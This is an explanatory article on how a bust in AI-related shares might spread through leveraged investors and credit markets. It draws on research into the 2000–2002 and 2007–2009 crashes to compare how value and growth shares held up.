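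With exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investor selling is less closely tied to sales of the underlying shares, because ETF shares trade on a stock exchange and one investor can sell to another without the fund selling anything. If sellers outnumber buyers, specialised trading firms buy the ETF's shares for less than its holdings are worth, exchange them with the fund for the underlying shares, and sell those.

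The effect of withdrawals on value shares also depends on which funds investors leave. Withdrawals from a fund that holds only AI shares do not force it to sell value shares, and investors who switch from that fund into a value fund raise the price of value shares. Only withdrawals from broad funds push all share prices down together.

Economists disagree about how far the market falls for a given withdrawal. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the share market by about $5, because so many large investors keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. If the same holds in reverse, withdrawing 1 per cent of the market's value would lower prices by about 5 per cent. At April's prices, though, 1 per cent of the American market is about $756 billion, a very large sum for investors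 to withdraw in a short time.

Researchers have looked for a lasting effect of index funds by studying shares that join an index. Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler (2005), in *Comovement*, found that shares added to the S&P 500 afterwards moved more closely with the other members. Joining the index doesn't change a company's business, so they attributed the shift to investors trading the index as a block. Da and Shive (2018), in *Exchange Traded Funds and Asset Return Correlations*, similarly found that shares moved together more when ETFs held and traded more of them.

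Chen, Singal and Whitelaw challenged the first finding in *Comovement Revisited* (2016). Companies usually join the S&P 500 after their shares have done well, and such shares tend to move more closely with the market whether or not the company joins the index. When the researchers compared new members with similar shares outside the index, almost all of the extra co-movement disappeared. Their result does not rule out an effect of ETFs, which grew much larger after the period covered by most of the earlier data. But it makes index membership a weak explanation for the large rises in correlation during crashes.

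Investors in ordinary funds also tend to keep their money invested longer. Ben-David and his co-authors found that hedge fund investors' withdrawals responded about three times as strongly to poor returns as mutual fund investors' did. Leveraged owners are the more likely source of sudden sales, so their size matters more than the size of index funds.

### How much leverage there was in 2026

Hedge funds are the largest group. Peck cites IMF figures that put their assets at $12.6 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and she calculates that they had borrowed $7.7 trillion of that. The other $4.9 trillion was investors' money, so their average leverage was about 2.6. Their total exposure was $42.2 trillion including the face value of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). Many of those contracts offset one another, so this total greatly overstates what the funds could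 lose.

Leverage also varies widely around the average. In *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai about the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, 樊 (2026) reports that hedge-fund leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013 and that a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

Some of the largest borrowers are multistrategy firms, which divide their capital among many teams that trade different assets. The research firm PivotalPath found that the ten largest had $2.2 trillion of assets on $360 billion of capital at the end of 2025 (*PivotalPath Found the Ten Largest Multistrategy Hedge Funds Run About $2.2 Trillion*, 2026). If those assets lost 1 per cent, or $22 billion, the firms would have to sell about $112 billion to return to their old leverage. Their American shareholdings overlapped more with one another's than with other hedge funds'.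 They hedge most of their positions, so a market fall alone might cost them little, but hedges of this kind failed in August 2007. PivotalPath also noted that many investors in these firms cannot withdraw for several years. Even so, the firms could still face margin calls.

By late November, leverage in shares looked very different from the Fed's record. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reported on 23 November that Goldman Sachs' share-trading desk had found hedge funds' leverage cut to a five-year low during the AI sell-off. Both findings can be right, because the Fed's detailed data run about two quarters late, according to *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of its spring report, and they cover bonds and derivatives as well as shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, still described hedge-fund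 leverage as high by historical standards, although one form of borrowing against government bonds had declined somewhat since July.

If Goldman's reading is right, the funds had less left to sell at the end of November than at the start of October. Forced selling may already have done harm by then, because these sales happen when funds cut leverage.

Hedge funds may also find it easier than before to raise cash. Walker (2026), in *Hedge fund portfolio liquidity hits record $13.8 trillion*, reports that the share of their assets they could sell within a day was at a record, although their short-term borrowing had also risen. Such measures are reassuring for one fund in a normal market, but less so when many funds try to sell the same assets on the same day.

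Much hedge-fund borrowing finances the Treasury basis trade. A fund buys a US government bond, known as a Treasury, and sells a future, a contract to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed today. The future usually costs slightly more than the bond, and the fund earns the difference. Because the difference is tiny, the fund borrows most of the purchase price in the repo market, using the bond as security for a loan that often lasts only one night. If lenders withdraw or the futures exchange demands more margin, the fund has to sell Treasuries quickly, as happened in March 2020.

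The trade could temporarily lower the price of an asset that many investors hold as protection against a crash. An AI bust could cause this if a firm with losses on shares cut its bond positions to raise cash, or if lenders raised margin requirements for everyone.

Nobody publishes a direct measure of the basis trade. The IMF's *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026) relies on indirect signs such as hedge funds' net short positions in Treasury futures. Hedge funds' total Treasury holdings give a rough upper limit. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds take record 7% share of Treasury market* gave their share as 7 per cent in September 2026, while Peck cites an IMF figure of 9 per cent for 2025, up from about 4 per cent in 2022. In a market of roughly $30 trillion, 7 to 9 per cent is between $2 trillion and $3 trillion. Part of that belongs to other trades. In its spring report, the Federal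 Reserve found that the basis trade had shrunk but that funds had largely replaced it with similar bets, such as trades on the gap between Treasury yields and the rates on interest-rate swaps.

A smaller example occurred in French government bonds in 2026. Market participants told the Bank of England that hedge funds cutting their leverage had helped push up French yields, which means bond prices fell. The effect on other government bond markets was limited.

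**Margin loans.** Individuals and funds also borrow from their brokers to buy shares. In the United States these loans passed $1 trillion in June 2025, according to FINRA, which oversees brokers there. The total includes some borrowing by hedge funds, so adding it to the figure for hedge fund borrowing would count some loans twice.

Under American rules, a customer may borrow up to half the price of a share and must then keep equity of at least 25 per cent of the account's value. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $50 of debt reaches that limit when the shares fall by one-third, to $66.67. Many brokers require more equity. Nvidia's falls of 2018 and 2022 were deep enough to trigger a margin call on shares bought with the maximum loan. A broker can sell anything in the account to cover the shortfall, including value shares that have held up well.

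Leveraged ETFs promise a multiple of the daily return on an index or a share, and American ones held somewhat more than $100 billion in 2025. To keep that multiple constant, they must buy on days when the price rises and sell on days when it falls. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return holds $200 of exposure for every $100 of capital. If the index falls by 5 per cent, its exposure drops to $190 and its capital to $90. It now needs only $180 of exposure, so it sells $10. A fund with the same capital that promises three times the return would sell $30. Even a fund that promises the opposite of the index's return has to sell after a fall, because its capital has grown and it must increase its short position to match.

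Other traders can easily predict how much leveraged ETFs will have to sell, so they can prepare to buy, but they can also sell first. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) lists leveraged ETFs, hedge funds and sellers of options among the possible forced sellers in bond markets. A fund tied only to Nvidia can deepen Nvidia's fall but has no value shares to sell, so the danger to value shares comes mainly from leveraged funds that follow broad indexes.

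## When a bust becomes a credit freeze, and what that does to sound companies

Forced selling lowers the price of a value share without harming the company's business, but a credit freeze can harm the business itself. In a freeze, even sound borrowers cannot get or renew loans on normal terms, so a company with loyal customers and steady profits may have to cancel projects or lay off staff. The company may even go bankrupt if a large loan falls due during the freeze.

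### Which busts have led to financial crises

Most collapses in share prices since the Second World War have passed without a financial crisis. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. They counted a rise in share or house prices as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices climbed more than one standard deviation above the country's trend and then fell by more than 15 per cent within three years. By this test, American shares were in a bubble from 1998 to 2000 and American houses from 2005 to 2007.

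The table gives their counts of post-war recessions, grouped by the bubbles in the preceding upswing. A crisis counts if it happened within two years of the recession's start.

| Bubble before the recession | Recessions | With a financial crisis | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Shares only | 37 | 7 | 19% |
| Housing only | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Shares and housing | 18 | 11 | 61% |

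About one in five recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone came with a financial crisis. Before the war, six of only ten such recessions did. These counts leave out bubbles that burst without causing a recession, so they probably overstate the risk of a financial crisis after a share bubble bursts.

Jordà and colleagues then divided the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than the country's average, and measured output per person five years after the recession began. The figures below show how many percentage points lower output was than after a recession without a bubble. The comparison controls for credit growth, so it excludes any harm that fast lending does on its own.

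| Bubble | Lending growth | 1870–2013 | Since the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Below average | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shares | Above average | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Housing | Below average | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Housing | Above average | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Housing and share bubbles both did more economic damage when lending had grown fast, but the difference was much larger for housing. Neither post-war figure for shares is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that credit makes bubbles dangerous therefore comes mainly from housing, whereas an AI bust would begin in shares and business debt.

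Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, looked at business debt separately, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They put a country in the "red zone" for business if, over three years, business debt grew by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP (the top fifth of the sample) and share prices rose by more than about 30 per cent after inflation (the top third).

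Countries spent a combined 75 years in this zone, and in 34 of those years (45 per cent) a crisis began within the next three years. The figure was 8 per cent when debt and share prices had both grown at a middling rate. It was 11 per cent when share prices had soared but debt growth was middling, and 19 per cent when debt had soared but share price growth was middling.

In 19 of the 75 cases, including Japan in 1988 and 1989, household debt and house prices were surging too, and 15 of those 19 preceded a crisis. The other 56 cases had no recorded housing boom, and 19 of them, or about a third, preceded a crisis. Those 56 cases are probably the closest historical match for a debt-financed AI boom. The risk is well above normal, even though most such booms did not end in a crisis.

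The two studies seem to disagree. Jordà and colleagues found no sign that faster credit growth made a post-war crisis more likely when the bubble was in shares alone. The findings may differ partly because they measured credit as all bank lending to businesses and households, including mortgages but not bonds. Greenwood and colleagues counted business loans and bonds together, which suits an AI boom better. But their threshold is high. With American output at roughly $30 trillion a year, business debt would have to grow over three years by about $2.7 trillion more than needed to keep pace with output.

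The red zone is also an imperfect warning, as it preceded only 20 of the 50 crises in the sample. Greenwood and colleagues caught 33 of the 50 with looser thresholds, but a crisis followed only 23 per cent of those warnings. Output grew at about its normal rate after false alarms from the red zone, but was almost 9 per cent lower than usual four years after correct warnings.

Crises were slow to arrive, with only 13 per cent of red-zone years followed by one within a year, so a calm year after a boom is little reassurance. The 75 cases also overlap, because one boom can last three years and affect several countries at once. This makes 34 of 75 a less certain estimate of the true odds than it appears. But the pattern held when the researchers ended their data before the 2008 crisis.

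### Why 2000 and 2008 ended so differently

Borrowing changes who bears the loss. An investor who pays $100 in cash for internet shares that then fall by 80 per cent loses $80 but owes nothing. Suppose instead that a bank has $100 of loans and $5 of its own capital. If it loses $4 on its loans, the rule for leveraged funds implies that it must shed another $76 of them to return to its old leverage of 20. No bank could do that quickly, but it can stop making new loans and refuse to renew old ones. The bank's $4 loss may therefore remove more credit from the economy than the shareholder's $80 loss.

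The bank also faces a danger from its funding, because overnight lenders who merely suspect a loss can withdraw their money the next morning, and the bank must then find cash at once. A company's shareholders cannot demand their money back from the company and can only sell their shares to someone else.

After 2000, most of the losses on internet shares fell on households, pension funds and mutual funds with little debt. In 2008, banks and other leveraged lenders held large amounts of mortgage debt, and many had funded it with short-term borrowing. *Asset Price Bubbles and Systemic Risk* (Brunnermeier, Rother and Schnabel, 2019) reports that subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, made up only 4 per cent of the American mortgage market when the housing bubble burst. The initial losses were small relative to the financial system, but they fell on institutions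 that could not absorb them.

A bust in one industry can cause a banking crisis if it ruins a major lender. Jordà and colleagues give the example of 1907, when failed copper speculation brought down United Copper and its main creditor, the Knickerbocker Trust. One of the largest waves of bank failures in American history followed.

A heavily indebted industry can also collapse without causing a banking crisis. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed enormous sums to lay fibre-optic cable and buy mobile-phone licences. Revenue fell short of their plans, and after their share prices collapsed, they could no longer raise money by selling new shares. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that had inflated its profits through accounting fraud, followed in July with more than $100 billion of assets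 on its books, the largest American bankruptcy up to that time.

No large American bank failed as a result. Much of the debt was in bonds, which were spread across insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. Banks had also split the large loans among themselves, and profits from their strong mortgage business helped offset the losses. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2002 that credit derivatives had helped too. These are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and banks had used them to pass some of their telecom risk to insurers and pension funds. Riskier companies had to pay much more to borrow that year, but sound companies could generally still get loans.

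The same kind of contract made matters worse in 2008, when the insurer AIG had sold so much protection on mortgage securities that it needed a government rescue. Spreading debt among many investors helps if they can bear the losses and nobody can suddenly withdraw their funding, but not if the risk ends up with a few leveraged firms.

Brunnermeier and colleagues estimated how much worse the financial system's extreme losses become when a particular institution is in trouble. They used monthly data on 1,264 financial institutions in 17 countries from 1987 to 2015. During a typical boom or bust in shares, this effect rose by about 22 per cent of the median level for a typical bank. For very large banks, the rise was almost 60 per cent in share busts and about 70 per cent in property busts. Except in share booms, the increase depended more on the banks, above all their size, than on how long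 or large the bubble was.

These results suggest that share busts can harm banks. But the measure is based on bank share prices, which tend to fall in any market slump. When Brunnermeier and colleagues allowed for this kind of built-in link, the effect of share bubbles was smaller in some of their tests. The measure also captures the risk of a crisis, and often no crisis follows.

### From the bank to a healthy company

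After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other banks struggled to renew their own short-term borrowing. *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ivashina, 2010) describes research by Ivashina and David Scharfstein, which found that new loans to large American borrowers fell by 47 per cent in the last quarter of 2008 from the quarter before, leaving them 79 per cent below their spring 2007 peak. Loans for investment and everyday business needs fell by only 14 per cent that quarter, but since the peak they had fallen nearly as much as loans for takeovers, buyouts and share repurchases.

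Companies also rushed to borrow while they could. Many had credit lines, under which a bank promises to lend up to a set amount on request. Ivashina and Scharfstein found that borrowers drew on these lines while the banks' short-term creditors were withdrawing their funding. If a bank can fund $10 billion of loans and its existing customers draw $7 billion from their lines, only $3 billion is left for everyone else, even though the bank's total loans are rising.

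Companies with weak credit did much of this borrowing, according to Tinbergen Institute's *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis* (2009), a summary of an early version of the research. Banks with more credit lines outstanding relative to their deposits cut lending more than others did. Companies want fewer loans in a recession, but that alone would not explain the larger cuts at these banks, which suggests that credit was also in short supply.

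The contract for a credit line usually sets conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to profit, and the bank can reduce or cancel the line if the company breaks them. A recession makes a breach more likely just when the company needs the money. In 2008, large companies could often sell bonds instead, and these sales made up for much of the lost bank lending. Companies that relied on banks had fewer options.

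**Debt that falls due.** A company with a ten-year loan can ignore a credit freeze in the third year, but in the tenth it must repay or refinance. *Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis* (Almeida, Campello and colleagues, 2012) measures the harm by comparing companies with much of their long-term debt due just after the crisis began in August 2007 with similar companies whose debt fell due later. Most had set these dates years before, so the dates revealed little about how well each business was doing.

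Companies with debt falling due cut their quarterly investment, measured as a share of capital, by 2.5 percentage points more than the others did. That difference equaled about a third of what they had been investing before the crisis. Scott Weisbenner, one of the researchers, called the other companies "just lucky" in a University of Illinois News Bureau statement. The comparison is good evidence that a freeze can damage a sound business, because the companies differed mainly in when they had to repay.

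*The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (Chodorow-Reich, 2014) studied about 2,000 nonfinancial companies. A company cannot easily switch banks, because a new lender knows less about it, so the study compared companies whose usual banks were in poor health after Lehman's failure with companies whose banks were healthier. Clients of the weaker banks were less likely to get a loan and cut more jobs. In an article about the research, *The collapse in bank lending in 2008-09 led directly to falling employment* (2014), Chodorow-Reich estimated that tight credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized companies in the year after Lehman's failure. He found no clear effect at the largest companies.

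Mehrotra and Sergeyev (2021), in *Financial shocks, firm credit and the Great Recession*, estimated that tighter credit to companies explained at most 18 per cent of the fall in employment across the American economy, mainly because companies created fewer jobs. The effects were stronger at new, young and middle-sized companies. Their estimate is lower than Chodorow-Reich's partly because his covers only the smaller companies in his sample, and partly because the two studies use different methods.

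Company size therefore matters a good deal to owners of value shares. A credit freeze could directly hurt a fund of small, cheap companies, while a fund of large ones is at greater risk from the accompanying recession than from the freeze itself, as customers lose jobs and cancel orders.

### Which value companies a freeze hurts most

A share can be cheap because the company has a lot of debt or because its sales drop sharply in recessions. Either makes a credit freeze more dangerous for the company. The table compares two invented companies that each bring in $100 million of cash in a normal year and spend $50 million on investment and $20 million on dividends. In a crisis, neither can renew its loans.

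| $ million | Steady company | Cyclical company with more debt |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow in the crisis year | 90 | 60 |
| Interest | 10 | 30 |
| Debt falling due | 20 | 200 |
| Left for investment and dividends | 60 | −170 |

The steady company can keep investing as planned and halve its dividend. The cyclical company is $170 million short even if it cancels all investment and pays no dividend. In a normal year, it would have replaced the $200 million loan with a new one. It now needs cash reserves, a reliable credit line or a buyer for some of its assets, and shareholders may lose everything if it has none of these.

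*Debt Overhang, Rollover Risk, and Corporate Investment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes research that compared companies' investment in eight European countries before and after 2008, allowing for changes in demand in each industry. Companies with more debt cut investment more, especially when they depended on weak banks.

Value funds tend to own many banks because bank shares are often cheap relative to book value. Banks are also highly leveraged, so they can both help cause the freeze and be damaged by it. Brunnermeier and colleagues also measured banks' average share price losses on the financial sector's worst days, and found that large banks were especially exposed during share market busts. An investor who swaps AI shares for a value fund full of large banks may still lose heavily in an AI bust if those banks have lent to the AI sector.

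Other value companies, such as food producers and household-goods makers with little debt, are better placed because they sell about as much in a recession as before. Mature companies also tend to have fewer projects that take years to pay off, so they can pay for investment from current income or postpone it without much harm. A young company that spends more than it earns needs new money every year. The labels "value" and "growth" do not match this distinction exactly, since some large growth companies hold a lot of cash, while utilities combine steady sales with heavy debt. An investor worried about a freeze would learn more from a company's debt, when that debt falls due and its cash reserves than from its price-earnings ratio.

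### How far required returns rise

Even a company that needs no loans can lose value in a crisis if investors require a higher return on its shares. In *Financial Crises and Risk Premia*, Muir (2017) used more than 140 years of data from 14 countries to test whether this happens in every kind of bad time. An early version of the paper covered 209 recessions, 71 financial crises and 24 wartime disasters. He used dividend yields, later share returns and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with safe ones) to estimate the extra return investors required for taking risk.

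Suppose a share costs $100 and pays $3 a year in dividends. If a crisis permanently lowers the expected dividend by 15 per cent and investors still want the same return, the price should also fall 15 per cent, to $85. If it falls to $60 instead, the new dividend of $2.55 gives a yield of 4.25 per cent rather than 3, so buyers at that price can expect a higher return than before.

Muir found that the returns investors required rose sharply in financial crises but only modestly in recessions or wars. Share prices fell in all three, but in financial crises they fell much more than the damage to the economy would explain. Household spending fell by similar amounts in financial crises and recessions, and fell most in wars. Weak banks and other financial institutions are therefore a more likely cause of the jump in required returns than economic hardship alone.

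The American evidence is limited because Muir counts only two financial crises in the United States over the past century, beginning in 1929 and 2007, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Most of his evidence comes from other countries and earlier periods, when governments often did less to support banks. Historians may also be more likely to record banking trouble as a crisis if share prices collapsed at the same time, which would exaggerate the contrast with recessions.

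If the contrast is real, it affects value and growth shares differently. The table uses the pricing formula given at the start to compare a company that does not grow with one whose cash flow grows by 5 per cent a year. Both lose two years of cash flow and then return to their earlier path.

| What changes | No growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Two years without cash flow | −14% | −5% |
| Required return rises from 8% to 10% | −20% | −40% |
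| Both | −34% | −45% |

When only cash flow suffers, the company without growth loses more, because more of its value comes from the next few years. The growing company loses more if the required return rises. In this example, value shares therefore fall more than growth shares in a recession that leaves required returns unchanged but less than growth shares in a financial crisis, although their own losses are far larger in the crisis. The calculation assumes that the required return rises equally for both companies. If investors fear that a cheap, indebted company will be unable to renew its loans, its required return will rise more, and value shares may lose their advantage.

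## What value shares lost in 2000–2002 and in 2007–2009

Value shares lost little when internet shares collapsed after March 2000, although a recession followed, and they lost about as much as growth shares in the financial crisis that began in 2007. This record looks almost the opposite of the worked example of two companies, in which the one without growth lost more in a recession and the growing one lost more in a financial crisis. *Hard Times* (Campbell, Giglio and Polk, 2013) attributes the 2000–2002 bust to investors demanding higher returns and the 2007–2009 bust to a fall in expected profits.

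### The two busts side by side

The table shows percentage returns, including dividends. The value and growth figures are for the Russell 1000 (large American companies) and the Russell 2000 (smaller ones), and come from RetireWire's *Periodic Table of Investment Returns* (2015). The whole-market figures, also for America, come from *Matrix Book 2024* (2024), a collection of yearly returns published by the fund manager Dimensional. The "largest fall" is the drop from the highest year-end value to the lowest later one.

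| | Large value | Large growth | Small value | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +7.0 | −22.4 | +22.8 | −11.4 |
| 2001 | −5.6 | −20.4 | +14.0 | −11.1 |
| 2002 | −15.5 | −27.9 | −11.4 | −21.1 |
| **2000–2002 together** | **−14.7** | **−55.5** | **+24.0** | **−37.9** |
| Largest fall | −20.2 | −55.5 | −11.4 | −37.9 |
| 2007 | −0.2 | +11.8 | −9.8 | +5.8 |
| 2008 | −36.9 | −38.4 | −28.9 | −36.7 |
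| **2007–2008 together** | **−37.0** | **−31.2** | **−35.9** | **−33.0** |
| Largest fall | −37.0 | −38.4 | −35.9 | −36.7 |

An investor who put $100 into each group at the end of 1999 had $85 left in large value shares three years later, $45 in large growth shares and $124 in small value shares. The three-year figure for large value shares slightly understates their fall, because they gained in 2000 before losing 20 per cent over the next two years.

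Large value and large growth shares fell by almost the same amount in 2008. In 2007, growth shares had gained 12 per cent, while large value shares returned nothing and small value shares lost 10 per cent. Over 2007 and 2008 together, large value shares lost about 6 percentage points more than large growth shares. The two groups' losses from their own peaks were nearly equal, because growth shares peaked a year later.

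Year-end figures also miss the second bust's low point in March 2009. Campbell and colleagues put the S&P 500's fall from September 2007 to March 2009 at 44 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the whole market between year-ends. Value investors who had to sell that March probably lost much more than the table shows.

The results also depend on how an index defines value shares. Over 2001 and 2002, Russell's large value index lost 20 per cent and its large growth index lost 43 per cent. The S&P/Citigroup indices divided the S&P 500 differently. According to figures from Callan, their value index lost 30 per cent and their growth index 33 per cent, so value shares gave hardly any protection on that measure.

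Dimensional's large value index lost 12 per cent over 2001 and 2002 but 49 per cent over 2007 and 2008. It did better than Russell's in the first bust and much worse in the second, so how well an index holds up in one crash is a poor guide to how it will do in the next.

### Lower profits or higher required returns

Under the pricing formula, a higher required return lowers a share's price but gives the owner a better return afterwards, whereas lost cash payments are not recovered. The table shows both changes for the earlier share, which costs $62.50 and pays $5 a year. Each lowers its price by 20 per cent.

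| | Price after the news | Yearly payment | Worth after ten years, payments reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $62.50 | $5 | $135 |
| Required return rises to 10% | $50 | $5 | $130 |
| Payment drops to $4 | $50 | $4 | $108 |

After the required return rises, the owner earns 10 per cent a year instead of 8 and nearly catches up within ten years. If investors calm down and accept 8 per cent again, the price returns to $62.50 at once. After the payment is cut, the owner still earns 8 per cent, but on a smaller sum, and makes up the loss only if the company's prospects improve.

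Nobody can observe investors' expectations directly, so Campbell and colleagues estimated them from quarterly American data for 1929 to 2010. The method works as follows:

1. Collect variables that may help to forecast share returns. Their fullest version uses five: the market's return above that on Treasury bills, the ratio of share prices to ten-year average earnings, the gap between long and short interest rates, the gap in valuation between small value and small growth shares, and the gap in yield between weaker and stronger corporate bonds.
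2. Estimate equations that forecast each variable's value next quarter from all their values this quarter. Economists call this a vector autoregression.
3. Subtract the forecast return from the actual one. What remains is the surprise.
4. Use the equations to work out how the quarter's surprises change the forecast returns for all later quarters. The discounted sum of these changes is the news about required returns.
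5. Count the rest of the surprise as news about cash flows.

In a formula,

surprise in return = cash-flow news − required-return news.

Suppose the equations forecast no change in the market, and it then falls 20 per cent. If they now forecast higher future returns worth 15 per cent of the price, 15 of the 20 points count as the effect of higher required returns and the other 5 as a lasting loss of expected cash flows.

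Campbell and colleagues ran three versions of their model. One used only the market return and the price-earnings ratio, another used all five variables, and the third used the same five but also required the results to fit a theory of why some shares earn more than others. In all three, higher required returns caused most of the fall in share prices after 2000, reversing a long decline in required returns that had pushed prices up in the 1990s. After 2007, expected cash flows fell first, and required returns did little to lower prices until late 2008.

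The versions differ on what caused the price drop in the autumn of 2008. In the two without the extra theory, much of the drop comes from a jump in required returns, which fits Muir's finding that required returns rise sharply in financial crises. In the version with the theory, it comes from very bad cash-flow news, because the yield gap between weaker and stronger corporate bonds had widened to about 3.2 percentage points. The 2009 rebound counts in that version as unexpected good news about profits, so later events can reverse even a loss that looks permanent at the time.

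Simpler figures support the broad contrast between the two busts. The ten-year average of company earnings kept rising for three quarters after the 2000 peak but fell steeply in the 2007–2009 bust. Business bankruptcies were flat in the first bust and climbed quickly in the second. Industrial production and truckers' diesel use also fell much further after 2007.

### Why lost profits would hurt value shares more

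Campbell and colleagues split a share's beta into its sensitivity to news about the market's cash flows and its sensitivity to news about the returns investors require. In the five-variable versions of their model, value shares since 1963 have been more sensitive than growth shares to cash-flow news and less sensitive to required-return news. That would explain why value shares held up after 2000 but not after 2007.

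Debt is one plausible reason. *Growth or Glamour?* (Campbell, Polk and Vuolteenaho, 2010) cites Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's view that value companies are often in financial distress and at risk of bankruptcy. A credit freeze hurts such companies most.

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than for the rest. In the two-variable version, large value shares since 1963 have a cash-flow beta of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for large growth shares. The difference is small, and the theory predicts the opposite. In the five-variable version that does not impose the theory, value shares have only slightly higher cash-flow betas than growth shares. The difference is clear only in the version that must explain why value shares have earned more on average, and a statistical test rejects that version at the 1 per cent level.

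### Objections to the method

*Return Decomposition* (Chen and Zhao, 2009) raises the main objection. Cash-flow news is whatever the forecasts of returns leave unexplained, so it includes any error in those forecasts. The errors may be large, because share returns are hard to forecast. In Campbell and colleagues' two-variable version, the forecasting equation explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in quarterly returns, and with five variables and no added theory it explains 4 per cent.

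Forecasting cash flows directly gives almost the same split, as long as both methods use the same information and include a measure of how expensive shares are. This answers the criticism that the result depends on which half is calculated as the remainder, but it doesn't help if the forecasting variables are poorly chosen. Campbell and colleagues tried many other combinations of variables, and the contrast between the two busts appeared in nearly all of them, though some results became very noisy when they used a shorter sample.

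*A Matter of Principle*, a draft accounting paper, argues that measures from this kind of decomposition fail basic consistency requirements for cash-flow news and expected-return news. If so, the measures may not fully capture what their labels describe.

Some buyers of internet shares in 1999 probably expected enormous profits that never came, rather than knowingly accepting a low return. Because the method relies on statistical forecasts of returns, it tends to record the fading of such hopes as a rise in required returns. Campbell and colleagues accept this and often call these movements "sentiment". The practical implication for an investor in value shares is much the same under either explanation, because a correction of exaggerated hopes for one industry need not reduce profits in any other.

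Hindsight is less of a problem than one might expect. When the researchers re-estimated their equations using only the data available at each date, the equations forecast very low returns in the late 1990s, and the forecasts rose quickly after the market turned in 2000. In the 2007–2009 bust, the forecasts did not rise much until the very end of 2008. Investors using these equations would therefore have had some reason to expect a recovery after 2000, but much less reason to expect one for most of 2008.

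### Cheap starting prices

A simpler explanation for the first bust is that value shares already lagged far behind growth shares, so they had little room to fall. Giannotto (2023), in *Trends in growth and value*, divides the total return of the Russell 1000 Growth index since December 1978 by that of the Value index, with the starting ratio set at 100. The ratio rose from 84.7 in May 1998 to 137.4 in February 2000, then fell to 51.2 by July 2006.

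The ratio's fall from 137.4 to 51.2 was much larger than its preceding rise, so value shares did more than recover what they had missed in the boom. But the ratio compares past returns and does not directly show how cheap the shares were. The valuation gap used by Campbell and colleagues is a better measure because it compares how much book value a dollar buys in small value and small growth shares. At the median since 1929, a dollar bought about 4.5 times as much book value in the value shares.

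This gap widened before the 2000 peak, as value shares became cheaper relative to growth shares, and narrowed over the years before the 2007 peak.

The explanations based on starting prices and required returns are largely compatible. When required returns fall during a boom, growth shares gain most, which widens the valuation gap between growth and value shares. The gap closes when required returns rise again. Under either explanation, value shares should hold up well after a boom that has made growth shares unusually expensive.

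By November 2021, long after the study, Giannotto's ratio had climbed back to 124.1. Interest rates then rose quickly, and in 2022 American shares had what FTSE Russell called their worst rout since 2008. The whole market lost 19.8 per cent that year, while Russell's large value index lost 7.5 per cent, according to YCharts. There was no financial crisis in 2022, so the episode supports both explanations for the first bust but shows little about how value shares would behave in a repeat of 2008.

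### The weight of banks

Value indices may also have done badly in 2008 simply because they contained so many banks, which were at the centre of the crisis.

A rough calculation suggests that value shares other than financial companies might have beaten growth shares by 7 to 10 percentage points in 2008. Russell's large value index lost 36.9 per cent that year, while growth shares lost 38 per cent. If financial companies made up a third of the value index at the start of the year and lost 55 per cent, the rest of the index lost about 28 per cent. If they made up only a quarter, the rest lost about 31 per cent. The weights and the 55 per cent loss are assumptions.

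Banks could thus explain why value shares lost their advantage in 2008, but not why an investor who avoided banks would still have lost more than a quarter of their money. Campbell and colleagues got the same split for both busts when they repeated their analysis with a valuation measure that leaves out financial companies. They concluded that the bad news about profits reached the whole economy. However, their check covered the market as a whole, so it does not establish how non-financial value shares compared with growth shares.

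In 2008, small value shares lost 29 per cent and small growth shares lost 39 per cent. Over 2007 and 2008 together, however, small value shares lost slightly more, 36 per cent compared with 34 per cent. Much of their apparent advantage in 2008 came from having already fallen in 2007.

### Earlier and later crashes

Campbell and colleagues identified twelve large booms and busts in American shares since 1929. They attribute the three that began in 1929, 1937 and 2007 mainly to falling profits, and call these "hard times". They attribute most of the others, including those after 1972 and 2000, mainly to changes in the returns investors require. The next table shows returns from Dimensional's own value indices alongside this classification.

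| Period | Main cause, by their account | Whole market | Large value | Small value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1932 | Profits | −69% | −76% | −86% |
| 1937 | Profits | −35% | −37% | −51% |
| 2007–2008 | Profits | −33% | −49% | −45% |
| 1973–1974 | Required returns | −40% | −25% | −43% |
| 2000–2002 | Required returns | −38% | 0% | +43% |

Large value shares lost more than the market in all three profit-driven busts and less in the other two. But the classification is partly circular, because one of the signs that Campbell and colleagues use to recognise hard times is a widening valuation gap between value and growth shares, which happens when value shares do worse than growth shares. Value shares were therefore unlikely to have done well in the periods they picked.

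Value shares have also fallen when the main problem was a rise in the returns investors required. Small value shares lost slightly more than the market in 1973 and 1974. In 1969, after a peak that the study also places outside the hard times, Dimensional's large value index lost 18 per cent and its small value index lost 29 per cent.

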